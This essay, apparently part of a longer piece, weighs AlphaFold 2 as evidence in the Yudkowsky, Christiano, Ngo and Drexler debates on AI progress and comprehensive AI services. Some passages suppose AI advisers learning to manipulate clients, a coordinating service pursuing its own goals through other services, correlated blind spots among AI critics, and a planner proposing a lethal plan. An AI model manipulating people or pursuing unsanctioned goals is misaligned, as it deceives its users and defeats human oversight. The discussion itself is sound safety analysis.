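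The results are also slightly awkward for Yudkowsky. He told Ngo it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that could converse like people and run their own companies but weren't much good at science. In mid-2026, agents could talk fluently and work for days but were still weak at open-ended research. They don't yet fully match his description, and this period may be short, but they show that an AI can learn a great deal about people before it becomes a good scientist. Ngo hoped for the reverse, a system that understands science deeply and people hardly at all. No general agent can be used to test that hope, because all of them learned from human writing.

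A closer test would use a system limited to molecular engineering that could invent its own questions and concepts within that field. It would still be narrow in that it couldn't take up unrelated tasks, but it would do the part of the work that Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed AlphaFold can't do. None of the 2026 studies tested a system like this.

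## What does AlphaFold say about the order and pace of AI progress?

AI has not mastered tasks in the order most people expected. It predicted protein structures before it could drive a car reliably through an ordinary city, although most adults can learn to drive and nobody can work out a protein's shape in their head. People could conclude that AI is further along than they thought. Yudkowsky suggested that surprises like this are also evidence that the task was easier than it looked.

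### Early successes and shallow tasks

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why AI keeps surprising people, Yudkowsky said that the tasks AI masters sooner than expected tend to need shallower thinking than people supposed. He thought this was a valid point related to the old complaint that people stop calling something AI once a computer can do it. He took GPT-3 partly as evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and partly as evidence that its task needed less thought.

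As a toy example, suppose there are seven tasks, and AI can do any task that needs thinking of depth 6 or less.

| Task | How deep it looks | How deep it is | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | Yes, as expected |
| B | 4 | 7 | No, a disappointment |
| C | 5 | 5 | Yes, as expected |
| D | 6 | 9 | No, a disappointment |
| E | 7 | 4 | Yes, a surprise |
| F | 8 | 8 | No, as expected |
| G | 9 | 6 | Yes, a surprise |

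Each column contains every number from 3 to 9 once, so people judge difficulty correctly on average. But they overrated the difficulty of both surprising tasks by three points. Anyone who took the 9 for task G at face value would conclude that AI could now do all seven tasks, when it still fails at three.

Yudkowsky's own examples were Go and self-driving cars. Many people thought Go would take much deeper thought than chess. He believed AlphaGo probably did think more deeply than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, but not by as much as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected. Driving, by contrast, looked well suited to machine learning, but the last 0.1% of driving conditions proved hard to handle with shallow techniques.

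Ngo thought a sensible rule of thumb would have predicted Go correctly, because Go resembles chess and computers had already mastered chess. He admitted that he hadn't been thinking much about AI at the time, so Yudkowsky could call this hindsight. Yudkowsky replied that the techniques used for chess had already failed at Go, and that people had recently seen sudden progress on driving.

How much of a surprise to blame on the task depends on what people were less sure about beforehand. Suppose biologists expected AI to predict protein structures in 2030, and it did so in 2020. Let σ_task be their uncertainty, in years, about the difficulty of the task, and σ_AI their uncertainty about the speed of AI progress. If both follow normal distributions, then

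share of the surprise due to the task = σ_task² / (σ_task² + σ_AI²)

With 6 years for the task and 3 for AI, the share is 80%, so the biologists should attribute eight of the ten years to an easier problem and two to faster AI.

A run of early successes is stronger evidence that AI is progressing faster than expected, because errors about separate tasks tend to cancel out while an error about the pace of AI affects every task. With these numbers, we would attribute 20% of the surprise to faster AI after one early success, but 71% after ten of the same average size. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against AlphaFold 2 alone than it would be against ten such successes. This assumes that somebody chose the ten tasks in advance, because counting only successes would bring back the bias in the table.

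### Could the argument excuse any result?

The claim that AI masters shallow tasks before deep ones could, by itself, explain any result. Nobody has a good way to measure a task's depth before seeing whether AI masters it, so people can call a task shallow if AI masters it early and deep if AI fails. To make the claim testable, they would have to commit beforehand to the order in which they expect AI to master tasks.

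Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions, between about 2008 and 2015, of what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky said none came to mind, and that on his model he wasn't supposed to know such things without "a rare flash of predictability". In an earlier conversation with Ngo, on 14 September 2021, he said he could in principle have worked out in 2014 that AI would master Go within two years, but he hadn't, and he couldn't remember anyone else doing so. He hadn't foreseen when AlphaFold 2 would arrive either.

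He thought, though, that mathematics was shallower than science, and said he would be astonished if keeping up with the best human mathematics proved harder for AI than developing nanotechnology. Ngo predicted in advance that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky pointed out that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics.

AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and none has developed nanotechnology, so progress has come in the order Yudkowsky expected. Ngo was right that AI would succeed at mathematics. It is much harder to say whether it did so through shallow thinking, because general-purpose models did the work and there is no agreed way to measure how deeply they reason.

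Another of Yudkowsky's forecasts did worse. He told Ngo that he expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars, though two months later he called this incautious and reduced it to a very tentative guess. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. But when Ngo asked what impressive technology might arrive first, Yudkowsky suggested online anime companions that hold humanlike conversations, because companies could release them without a regulator's approval, and companions like that appeared within a few years.

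He also made a prediction about pace when Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky talked later that September. He expected AI to take less and less time to go from first being competent at a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it, as he thought it had from chess to Go. AlphaFold 2 can't be used to test this, because protein structure prediction never had a human champion.

### How far ahead of schedule was AlphaFold 2?

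CASP, the blind test of structure prediction, provides a long record of progress. The table gives the best team's median GDT score in the hardest category. The older scores are approximate because DeepMind published them as a chart. The proteins also change from round to round.

| Round | Year | Best median score |
|---|---|---|
| CASP7 to CASP11 | 2006 to 2014 | Roughly 30 to 40, with no steady rise |
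| CASP12 | 2016 | About 40 |
| CASP13 | 2018 | 58.9 (AlphaFold) |
| CASP14 | 2020 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

The best score rose by 28.1 points between 2018 and 2020. The number of years of earlier progress this represents depends heavily on which earlier years you compare it with:

| Earlier progress | Points a year | Years needed for 28.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016, generously assuming a rise of ten points | 1.0 | 28 |
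| 2016 to 2018, using the runner-up's score of 52.5 in 2018 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 2016 to 2018, using the first AlphaFold's score | 9.5 | 3 |

The choice of metric matters as well. GDT can't go above 100, so points probably become harder to gain near the top. An alternative is to measure how quickly the shortfall from 100 shrinks. It went from about 60 to 41.1 between 2016 and 2018, which is a factor of 1.46, and then from 41.1 to 13.0 by 2020, a factor of 3.16. At the earlier pace, the second improvement would have taken

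2 × ln(3.16) / ln(1.46) ≈ 6 years

This is twice the figure in plain GDT points for the same period. A biologist might care more about how many predictions are accurate enough to compete with experiment. About two thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions at CASP14 scored above 90, the informal standard for that accuracy. Earlier methods had hardly ever scored that high on difficult proteins, so this measure has almost no earlier trend to extend.

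Progress was smoothest on an intermediate step that CASP also tested, predicting which residues touch each other. The best group's precision rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, and academic groups achieved this without DeepMind. Researchers who followed those scores had good reason to expect better structures soon.

Yudkowsky distrusts this sort of evidence. He told Ngo he isn't impressed when somebody finds a metric in hindsight that makes progress look continuous, unless people at the time were using it to predict the right capabilities. The contact scores only partly meet this standard, because researchers were watching them at the time but the 2020 result still astonished CASP's own assessors.

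Christiano ran into the same problem with Go. He first measured progress in stones, a unit based on the handicaps that Go players give each other, and put AlphaZero about five or six years ahead of schedule. Then he used Elo, the chess rating system. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and AlphaZero stood about 3,200 above the best program of 2012. It had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead. After some allowance for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years, which he agreed was a lot more than five. Yudkowsky had worried that someone chose stones in hindsight to make the trend look smooth. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

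### What Yudkowsky and Christiano said about AlphaFold

Christiano argues in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that slightly weaker AIs will already have changed the world a great deal before any AI transforms it abruptly. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay on 14 September 2021, and Yudkowsky brought up AlphaFold or protein folding in five messages.

He first used AlphaFold to argue that a forerunner need not have an effect in proportion to its successor's. The original AlphaFold foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods of finding a protein's shape, and neither had much impact on the wider world. Later he listed AlphaFold 2 among historical cases of sudden progress, along with fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the step from chimpanzees to humans. He thought its ingredients had probably already been scattered across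 AI research, and that DeepMind's secret was knowing how to combine them.

He also said that AlphaFold 2, like AlphaGo and GPT-3, surprised people who expect smooth progress, because they would have expected somebody else to build a system 90% as good first. In the fourth message he asked sarcastically whether programs that write asteroid games and solve protein folding were the weaker systems Christiano had in mind. Finally, he asked whether AlphaFold 2 already counted as a strange prototype that had jumped to a giant impact, or whether Christiano would say no because it hadn't doubled GDP.

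Christiano replied that he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, guessed that its value was "pretty small", and said nothing more about it that day.

The CASP scores support Yudkowsky's point about forerunners. The first AlphaFold scored about two thirds as much as AlphaFold 2 on the hardest proteins, and nobody else had done better. But DeepMind's lead didn't last long. In July 2021, on the same day DeepMind's full paper appeared, David Baker's group published RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Baker's group had heard DeepMind outline its method at the CASP14 meeting, so RoseTTAFold is better evidence of fast imitation than of independent discovery.

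### Would a crowded field have jumped?

Christiano's view allows for jumps. When he and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November, Christiano said a giant leap would surprise him if many people were already making slow, steady progress on a problem. He also expected that many people would usually be working on a problem if it was worth a lot of money. AI that could transform the world would be worth an enormous amount, so he expected its field to be crowded long before anyone built it, and earlier systems to do nearly as well at anything it could do.

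They tested this on EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky first suggested that it might flatly refute Christiano. Christiano wanted to know how fast earlier progress had been, how many people had been trying to improve that score, and how hard the new team had tried. The improvement was perhaps fourfold, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. DeepMind soon published similar results and seemed not to have cared much about the score. Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point".

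On the same questions, the evidence from AlphaFold 2 is more mixed. Progress had already been fast since 2016, which supports Christiano's view. But in another conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra explained that Christiano expects smooth progress in measures that many people are working to improve, such as the cost of air travel per mile, and not in measures that almost nobody is working on, such as the height an early aeroplane could reach. By that standard, GDT should have risen fairly smoothly, because about 100 groups entered CASP14 and were trying to raise it.

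Christiano's best reply would probably be that DeepMind spent more on structure prediction than earlier groups had. The field had plenty of researchers, but most worked in small academic groups, while DeepMind had a large engineering team and Google's computers. He had explained AlphaGo in much the same way, as the result of a large laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers. On this view, AlphaFold 2 is a moderate surprise, but it would have been a much bigger one if dozens of companies had already been spending as much as DeepMind.

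But his guess that it had little value looks wrong. He had said that a tenfold return on the cost of research wouldn't surprise him in a case picked for its success, but that a much larger one would. DeepMind hasn't published what AlphaFold 2 cost. If it cost $50 million, a tenfold return would be $500 million. Measuring one structure in the laboratory costs very roughly $100,000, so AlphaFold 2 would reach that return by saving 5,000 measurements. Its actual return is probably much higher, even though a prediction is usually worth less than a measurement.

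Christiano also objected, fairly, to arguing from single cases. He told Yudkowsky that you can't win much by citing isolated events to which he would have given a 10% chance. If 20 fields each have an independent 10% chance of a large jump, the chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. People remember protein folding because it jumped. Machine translation and image recognition, which Christiano described as long slogs, get less attention in these arguments.

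Yudkowsky thought the AI that ends the world might still come from an uncrowded part of a huge field. He said technical advances very often happen where there is too little investment for several teams to be trying the same thing. Carl Shulman replied that very large leaps in performance are rare in computer science, and that expecting one just as AI begins to speed up its own development adds a separate miracle to the forecast.

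Investment has followed Christiano's forecast more closely than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said that observers should start to weakly favour Christiano's picture once spending on single projects to build general AI passed $50 billion. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres, and technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. AlphaFold 2 is a weak guide to how suddenly the main line of AI research will advance, because that research is far more crowded than structure prediction was in 2018.

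### Did AlphaFold 2 affect the economy?

Yudkowsky told Ngo on 14 September 2021 that, as far as he knew, people hadn't really done much with AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had released the program's code only two months earlier, so this was a reasonable claim at the time. He also said that AlphaFold 2 had had "no visible impact on GDP", and he expected GDP to stay on its existing trend until the world ended.

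DeepMind's free database of predicted structures grew from about 350,000 in July 2021 to more than 200 million a year later. By late 2025, DeepMind counted over three million users in more than 190 countries. A study DeepMind commissioned from the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may be because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner.

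The finding also counts against Yudkowsky's idea that AlphaFold 2 would start replacing other methods. Laboratories have kept measuring structures, and the Protein Data Bank has grown by roughly 70,000 entries since late 2020. Predicted structures often help experimenters interpret their data.

Drug discovery has moved more slowly. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AlphaFold 2's predicted structure of the protein CDK20, a possible target in liver cancer whose structure nobody had measured. Within 30 days, and after making only seven compounds, it found a molecule that binds to the protein. The molecule was a useful starting point, but it bound weakly and was a long way from a medicine. Isomorphic Labs hoped to begin human trials by the end of 2025, then postponed that goal to the end of 2026. No regulator has yet approved a drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction.

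The second part of Yudkowsky's remark still holds, but it sets a very high standard. If AlphaFold 2 saved laboratories 20,000 measurements a year at $100,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, or less than 0.002% of world output. National statisticians revise their figures by far more than this. Because the database is free, most of its benefit would enter GDP only later, through products that researchers develop with its help.

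AI as a whole now measurably adds to American GDP, mainly because companies are building so many data centres, though much of the money goes on imported equipment. Clear gains in productivity are harder to find. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. In 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Both estimates predate the strongest current models and could easily be too low.

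Christiano expects much more growth. He predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. A four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year. Recent growth of roughly 3% fits Yudkowsky's forecast so far, but it doesn't refute Christiano's, which is about more capable AI.

### Is regulation the obstacle?

Yudkowsky blamed regulation for the small economic effect, telling Ngo that "bureaucratic sclerosis" holds back GDP more than the limits of technology do. He said companies already know how to manufacture houses cheaply, but the building industry got rules passed that prevent it. He also said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it faster would make little difference. He expected businesses to use AI mostly where rules are weak, and GDP to change little until some AI was powerful enough to bypass the rules entirely.

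Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but didn't find the explanation very compelling. He doubted that the barriers were anywhere near severe enough to cause such a sudden change, though he said he didn't yet have strong arguments for this. Shah, commenting a week later, thought Yudkowsky had a fair point and moved somewhat towards expecting fewer AI products to be in use before dangerous systems appear.

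Christiano and Cotra objected more specifically that rapid growth would probably begin in manufacturing, computer hardware and shipping, which face fewer restrictions than housing and medicine. Companies in those industries can adopt AI without needing the public or a regulator to trust it.

The vaccine example is also weaker than it sounds. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Much of the time in between went on trials, including one with 30,000 volunteers that had to run until enough of them had caught the virus. Nobody knew in January whether the vaccine would work. A drug that starts from an AlphaFold structure faces the same uncertainty, which quicker paperwork would not remove. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly because they don't work well enough or aren't safe.

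AlphaFold 2 faced almost no regulation, and biologists quickly adopted its free database. AlphaFold 2's effect on GDP has been small mainly because a protein's shape is only one input to long and expensive projects. Industrial enzymes would be a better test of Yudkowsky's account, because companies can sell many of them without clinical trials. If AI-designed enzymes spread quickly through recycling and detergents while equally promising drugs wait for approval, regulation is probably the main obstacle. If the enzymes are also slow to arrive, the delay more likely comes from laboratory work and manufacturing.

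## Could many systems like AlphaFold add up to general capability?

AlphaFold 2 speeds up one step in projects that have many steps. People could build a narrow system for each of the other steps, then for the steps of every other kind of work, until the systems together could do whatever a general agent can. Drexler described a future much like this in *Reframing superintelligence*, which he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). If he is right, people could have most of the benefits of very advanced AI without building the kind of agent Yudkowsky fears.

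Drexler is better known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, Ngo noted that Drexler promotes nanotechnology as a precise way of manufacturing things, not as machines that copy themselves. Ngo saw a parallel in CAIS, which replaces a self-improving AI with an industry that makes better AI.

### Services that build services

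In Drexler's model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing superintelligence*, defines a service more tightly as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but each job starts with one text and ends with another, and the translator gains nothing by influencing what happens afterwards.

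A fixed list of services would always leave some tasks uncovered. Drexler answers that building a new service is also a task. It involves working out what the client wants, proposing designs, and training, testing, monitoring and upgrading a model. By 2019, programs already did some of this work, such as searching for better network designs. As they take over more of it, the collection of services can handle an unfamiliar request by building a new system for it. Drexler counts this as general intelligence, although no single system has it. Some services would also improve the tools for building services, so progress could become very fast without any program rewriting itself.

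To match requests to services, Drexler imagines a map of tasks, with similar tasks close together and each service covering an area. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as lists of numbers, and programs often compare two such lists, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Requests could be matched to services by representing each as a list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Each request would go to the most similar service or, if no existing service was suitable, to a slower and more expensive one that trains a new service. For example, a request to predict the shape of an artificial polymer might be close to AlphaFold but outside the range of molecules it covers. The difficulty would then be finding enough measured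 polymers to train a new service.

Drexler acknowledged that people still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected this to continue for some time. The work that went into designing AlphaFold 2 shows how large this exception is.

### Why agents are products

Drexler accepts that people may build agents, and he counts an agent that drives a car to a chosen address as a service. He writes that "Agents are products, not development tools", meaning that research and development drive progress in AI, and that an agent with open-ended aims would add little to them.

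He thinks people expect otherwise because they take animals as their model. An animal has to learn, act and survive in one body, but engineers can train a system on data from many places and then release copies that no longer learn. A biologist's copy of AlphaFold 2, for example, learns nothing from the proteins it predicts. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of the report makes a similar comparison with physical tools. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but people built cars, cranes and guns separately.

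Drexler also argues that optimising a system harder can make it safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because the extra seats would slow it down. Similarly, if developers penalise wasted computing, an AI trained for one bounded task should lose abilities the task doesn't need. Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars suggests a limit to this argument, because a system that drives red cars would save no computing by losing its ability to drive blue ones. So optimisation removes dangerous abilities only if they need extra resources. Such abilities would have needed extra resources in AlphaFold 2, because an understanding of people would have taken up space in the network.

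### Where human goals come in

In CAIS, people decide which services to build and what counts as good work. Drexler separates three roles people can have in AI research: taking part in it, guiding it by setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring it for danger. Only taking part necessarily slows the research, so he thinks basic AI research could become very fast while people still guide and monitor it. Applications that affect the world directly would need more human involvement, with help from AI models that predict what people would approve of.

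For large decisions, Drexler expects AI to offer options and leaders to choose among them. The danger is that an AI adviser will learn to manipulate its clients. Suppose a piece of advice would produce a result worth V if the client followed it and nothing otherwise, and the client follows it with probability P. An adviser trained on what actually happens learns to maximise

P × V

and so gains by being persuasive. Drexler suggests training it on V alone. If one plan is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while another is worth 8 and has a 90% chance, training on results favours the second plan, by 7.2 to 5. Drexler's method favours the first.

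This removes the reward for persuasion, but a plan with a terrible side effect can still score well if V leaves out that side effect. So Soares's point that a plan can be dangerous no matter what produced it still applies. Drexler accepts that safety would depend on how well the AI assesses its options. He also expects competition to favour advisers that tell clients what they like to hear.

### What Drexler has said about AlphaFold

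Drexler's report predates AlphaFold 2. His main examples are translation, driving, games and engineering design, though he also mentions networks that predict the properties of molecules. Anyone who cites AlphaFold 2 as confirmation of CAIS is therefore adding an argument that isn't in the report.

He has written little about AlphaFold since. When he reassessed the report in 2023, he mentioned protein design and structure prediction only in a list of services he expected to spread, along with image generation and robot control. Most of the reassessment was about large language models.

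His interest in protein engineering goes back to at least 1981, when he proposed designing proteins as a first step towards molecular machines. He argued then, much as Yudkowsky did later, that designers could choose sequences that fold predictably.

### A molecular engineering project

A hypothetical project shows what CAIS would mean in practice. A water company wants a protein that binds lead in drinking water but not calcium, which is much more plentiful. The protein should also release the lead when someone rinses the filter with weak acid, so that the company can reuse it.

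Drexler sketches a general system for jobs like this. One part discusses the aim with the client, and another turns the discussion into a formal specification. At the centre, programs generate designs, simulate them and score them, again and again, and a shared library stores the useful ones. Applied to the filter, it looks roughly like this:

| Step | What it optimises | Over what period | Who holds the goal |
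|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A clear statement of what the filter must do | Days | The company and its engineers |
| Candidate design | The fit between a protein and the specification | Minutes per candidate | The engineers, who chose the score |
| Structure prediction | Nothing when it runs; training reduced its errors | Minutes | Nobody within the step |
| Simulation | Nothing; it estimates how tightly the protein holds each metal | Hours or days | Nobody within the step |
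| Laboratory testing | The lead removed, and the information gained from each batch | Weeks per batch | The engineers, or a program that picks the next batch |
| Review | The chance of finding faults before anyone drinks the water | Months | The company, regulators and any AI critics they use |

AlphaFold 3 could do the structure prediction because it handles metal ions, though few of the structures it was trained on contain lead. Neither it nor the simulation program would need information about the filter's purpose. Most of the steps are short, and the longest ones involve people anyway.

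But the whole project might take a year, and some decisions don't belong to any one step. Suppose the first three batches hold the lead well but don't release it in acid. Someone has to decide whether to redesign the protein, use a stronger acid or give up on reusable filters. That requires understanding the chemistry, the budget and what the company wants. A person can make the decision, but if an AI service makes it, that service has a goal covering the whole year.

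Biologists already combine narrow systems in this way. David Baker's laboratory developed RFdiffusion, which generates new protein shapes, and ProteinMPNN, which finds amino-acid sequences to fit them. Researchers often run AlphaFold 2 on the sequences and keep those it predicts will fold as intended. In 2023 Baker's group tested fewer than 100 designs for each of five target proteins and found binders for all five. This is good evidence that narrow services can be more useful together than separately. People chose the targets and decided how to connect the programs, so it is much weaker evidence that services can organise themselves.

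### One general learner or many specialists?

Ngo agreed with Drexler that services might replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. For example, an AI could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding the law as lawyers do. But he thought CAIS faced a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

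Ngo's main reason was that many tasks don't split neatly. While writing his comments, he kept revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing. He allowed that an advanced AI might have separate modules, but he expected modules that developed freely in training to outperform ones whose jobs people had specified, because people don't know the best way to divide up thinking. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and calling the lobes services wouldn't make the person any safer.

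Shah based a similar objection on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language, researchers got better results by training one network on a whole task than by assembling parts they had designed. He expected structured systems to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated ones to overtake them later. In emails that Shah posted with permission, Drexler replied that unified agents seem simpler and more efficient only because people imagine their workings hidden in a box, and that whatever is in the box must still do everything a full set of services would do.

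AlphaFold's own history supports Shah on this point. The original AlphaFold used a network to predict distances between residues and a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 replaced this with a network trained end to end, from aligned sequences to coordinates, and it did far better, though other changes also helped. But the integrated network was still narrow. Shah treated whether systems will be modular and whether they will pursue long-term goals as separate questions. AlphaFold 2 became less modular without acquiring any goals, so the success of an integrated system on one task doesn't by itself show that dangerous agents will outperform other systems.

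Ngo developed his objection in September 2020, two months before the CASP14 results. He distinguished two approaches to training AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns broad skills on some tasks and applies them to very different ones with little or no further training. He compared the task-based approach to electricity, a general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. GPT-3 was his example of the generalisation-based approach, because it learned to predict text and could then do many other language tasks.

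Ngo expected task-based training to achieve a lot wherever data was plentiful, perhaps even in medicine, law and mathematics. He doubted that it could produce a good chief executive, because nobody can collect millions of examples of running a company, and each decision depends on the industry, competitors, governments and the company's own culture. He thought an AI would become a good chief executive sooner if it used other tasks to learn how to plan and pick up new skills.

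AlphaFold 2 is a nearly pure case of task-based training, and both Drexler and Ngo would have predicted its success. It therefore can't show which of them is right about whether task-trained systems could do a chief executive's job. Mathematics is more informative, because Ngo thought task-based training might be enough for it, but general-purpose models succeeded at it instead.

### The cost of training from scratch

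In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett put the objection in economic terms. He had taken Drexler's report to mean that companies would train a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so automation would spread slowly through the economy. But companies had learned to train one large "foundation model" on broad data and adapt it cheaply to particular jobs.

If n is the number of tasks, C the cost of training a separate model for each, F the cost of a foundation model and c the cost of adapting it to one task, the comparison is between

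n × C and F + n × c

Barnett imagined C as $1 trillion, F as $999 billion and c as $1 billion:

| Tasks automated | Separate models | One adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

The first task costs the same either way, but every later one is a thousand times cheaper with the foundation model. Barnett concluded that automation could spread quite suddenly, and that only a few companies could afford the leading models. He still expected many of the adapted models to be specialised, because small models cost less to run, and a translation model could be much smaller than one that ran a company.

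Barnett's argument is weaker for tasks like structure prediction. AlphaFold 2 needed only modest computing power to train, so DeepMind had little to save by starting from a general model. Even so, much the same savings he described have appeared within protein science, where one narrow network became the basis for another. Baker's group made RFdiffusion by further training RoseTTAFold, its structure predictor, to generate protein shapes.

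In 2023 Drexler said that language models had weakened, significantly but not decisively, his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated than a set of services. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. But he still thought his basic account fitted the world quite well, because people adapt general models to particular jobs, and he knew of no persuasive case that powerful unitary agents are more valuable or safer.

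In the comments on Barnett's essay, a reader disputed his remark that Drexler had been right to expect millions of AIs instead of one unified system. The reader argued that copies of GPT-4 have the same values and memories and no rival factions, so in the sense that matters there were only a handful of AIs. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies didn't work together towards long-term goals and could behave quite differently when given different prompts. The reader thought companies were heading towards agents anyway. Barnett described the products of 2023 accurately, but the reader's prediction has proved right, since copies of the same general model now work together on research for days.

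Building many systems from the same foundation model also affects safety. Drexler wants AI critics to check the work of other AIs, which helps most when their mistakes are independent. If each of three critics independently misses a fault 10% of the time, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if they share a foundation model, and half of each critic's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss the fault about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. Barnett warned that a flaw in a base model might spread through the economy in this way. Drexler replied to such worries in 2023 that developers can make models differ through training and prompting.

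AlphaFold 3 learned mostly from molecular structures, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model that designs proteins. This is a reason to keep specialised systems even where a general model could do the job slightly better.

### Who would coordinate the services?

Ngo thought the most dangerous part of CAIS might be the service that combines the others. To handle new tasks, this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow complicated plans to completion. Developers can easily confine AlphaFold to one protein at a time, but the overseer would need to keep track of the filter project from one batch to the next. If it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them.

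Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building the overseer out of bounded services too. One service might schedule the laboratory, another might compare results with the specification, and a third might alert the engineers to anything unexpected. Ngo thought their real disagreement would then be about whether such a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

Alexander wondered whether tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, need general common sense. Drexler agrees that some services will need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they go, but doesn't think this makes them agents. Alexander also suspected that agents might be easier to train than services if the best training turned out to be practice in simulated worlds. Language models are some evidence against this, because they acquired broad knowledge by predicting text before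 developers trained them to act.

He was still unsure whether intelligence requires agency to decide what to find out. People choose which books to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to try first. AlphaFold 2 never has to make such choices, but the filter project requires them because each batch takes weeks and the engineers can test only a few of the possible designs.

Researchers have since tried using AI to coordinate narrow tools. In 2025 a team from Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described a "virtual lab" in which language-model agents played a lead scientist and several specialists. With some guidance from a human researcher, the agents planned how to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. They chose to combine a protein language model, a version of AlphaFold for protein complexes and a physics-based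 modelling program. They designed 92 nanobodies, two of which bound new variants particularly well in laboratory tests.

This looks a lot like CAIS, with AlphaFold as one service among several. But a general-purpose model connected the services, as Ngo had expected, rather than a set of narrow coordinators. The model also did its job without showing any sign of long-term aims, which fits Drexler's view better than Ngo's worry. The project was short and people made and tested the proteins, so it is a weak test of both views.

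### Outcomes that no single part represents

Drexler rejects the idea that a collection of capable AIs must behave like one large agent. In economics, a rational agent's choices fit a utility function, a single score that ranks every outcome. A group of rational agents need not have one. Suppose three AI reviewers rank designs A, B and C for the water filter:

- The reviewer for performance prefers A to B and B to C.
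- The reviewer for cost prefers B to C and C to A.
- The reviewer for safety prefers C to A and A to B.

The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Each reviewer's preferences are consistent, but no single score can produce the group's cycle.

The example shows that a system of services doesn't have to act like an agent, though it still might. The water company needs a decision, so it will probably combine the three opinions into one overall score. Once it does, the system as a whole pursues a single outcome. Drexler acknowledges that people could build agents out of services, and he calls the accidental emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern.

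A system can also push towards a result that none of its parts is scored on. For example, if the design library suggested whichever filters had sold best, it would slowly fill with short-lived designs, because filters that wear out early are replaced more often and so sell more. This would happen even though no service had a target for how long a filter lasts.

Something similar has happened with AlphaFold 2. In 2022 Baker's group searched for sequences that AlphaFold 2 confidently predicted would fold into chosen kinds of structure. When the researchers made these proteins, most didn't dissolve properly, so the search had found sequences that scored well with the network but did poorly in the lab. New sequences designed with ProteinMPNN for the same shapes worked far more often. A long search is likely to pick candidates whose scores are too high. If 10,000 candidates are equally good and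 their scores contain normally distributed errors, the top candidate's score will on average be almost four standard deviations too high.

Neither the search program nor AlphaFold 2 was designed to produce proteins that fail, but together they often did. These failures were harmless because the combined system worked only on protein sequences, and easy to detect because the laboratory could test the results. An unintended outcome would be much more dangerous if one of the services could anticipate what people would do and plan around it.

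The computer scientist Wei Dai pressed this point in the discussion of Shah's summary. He asked why someone couldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out its plans, and give both access to the internet. He also asked what would stop the planner from responding to a request for a cancer cure with a plan that killed everyone. Shah agreed that keeping the planner's task bounded would not by itself prevent this. He said the dangerous steps would be in the plan, not in the service that wrote it. He thought this would make them easier to find and fix, but couldn't really say why.

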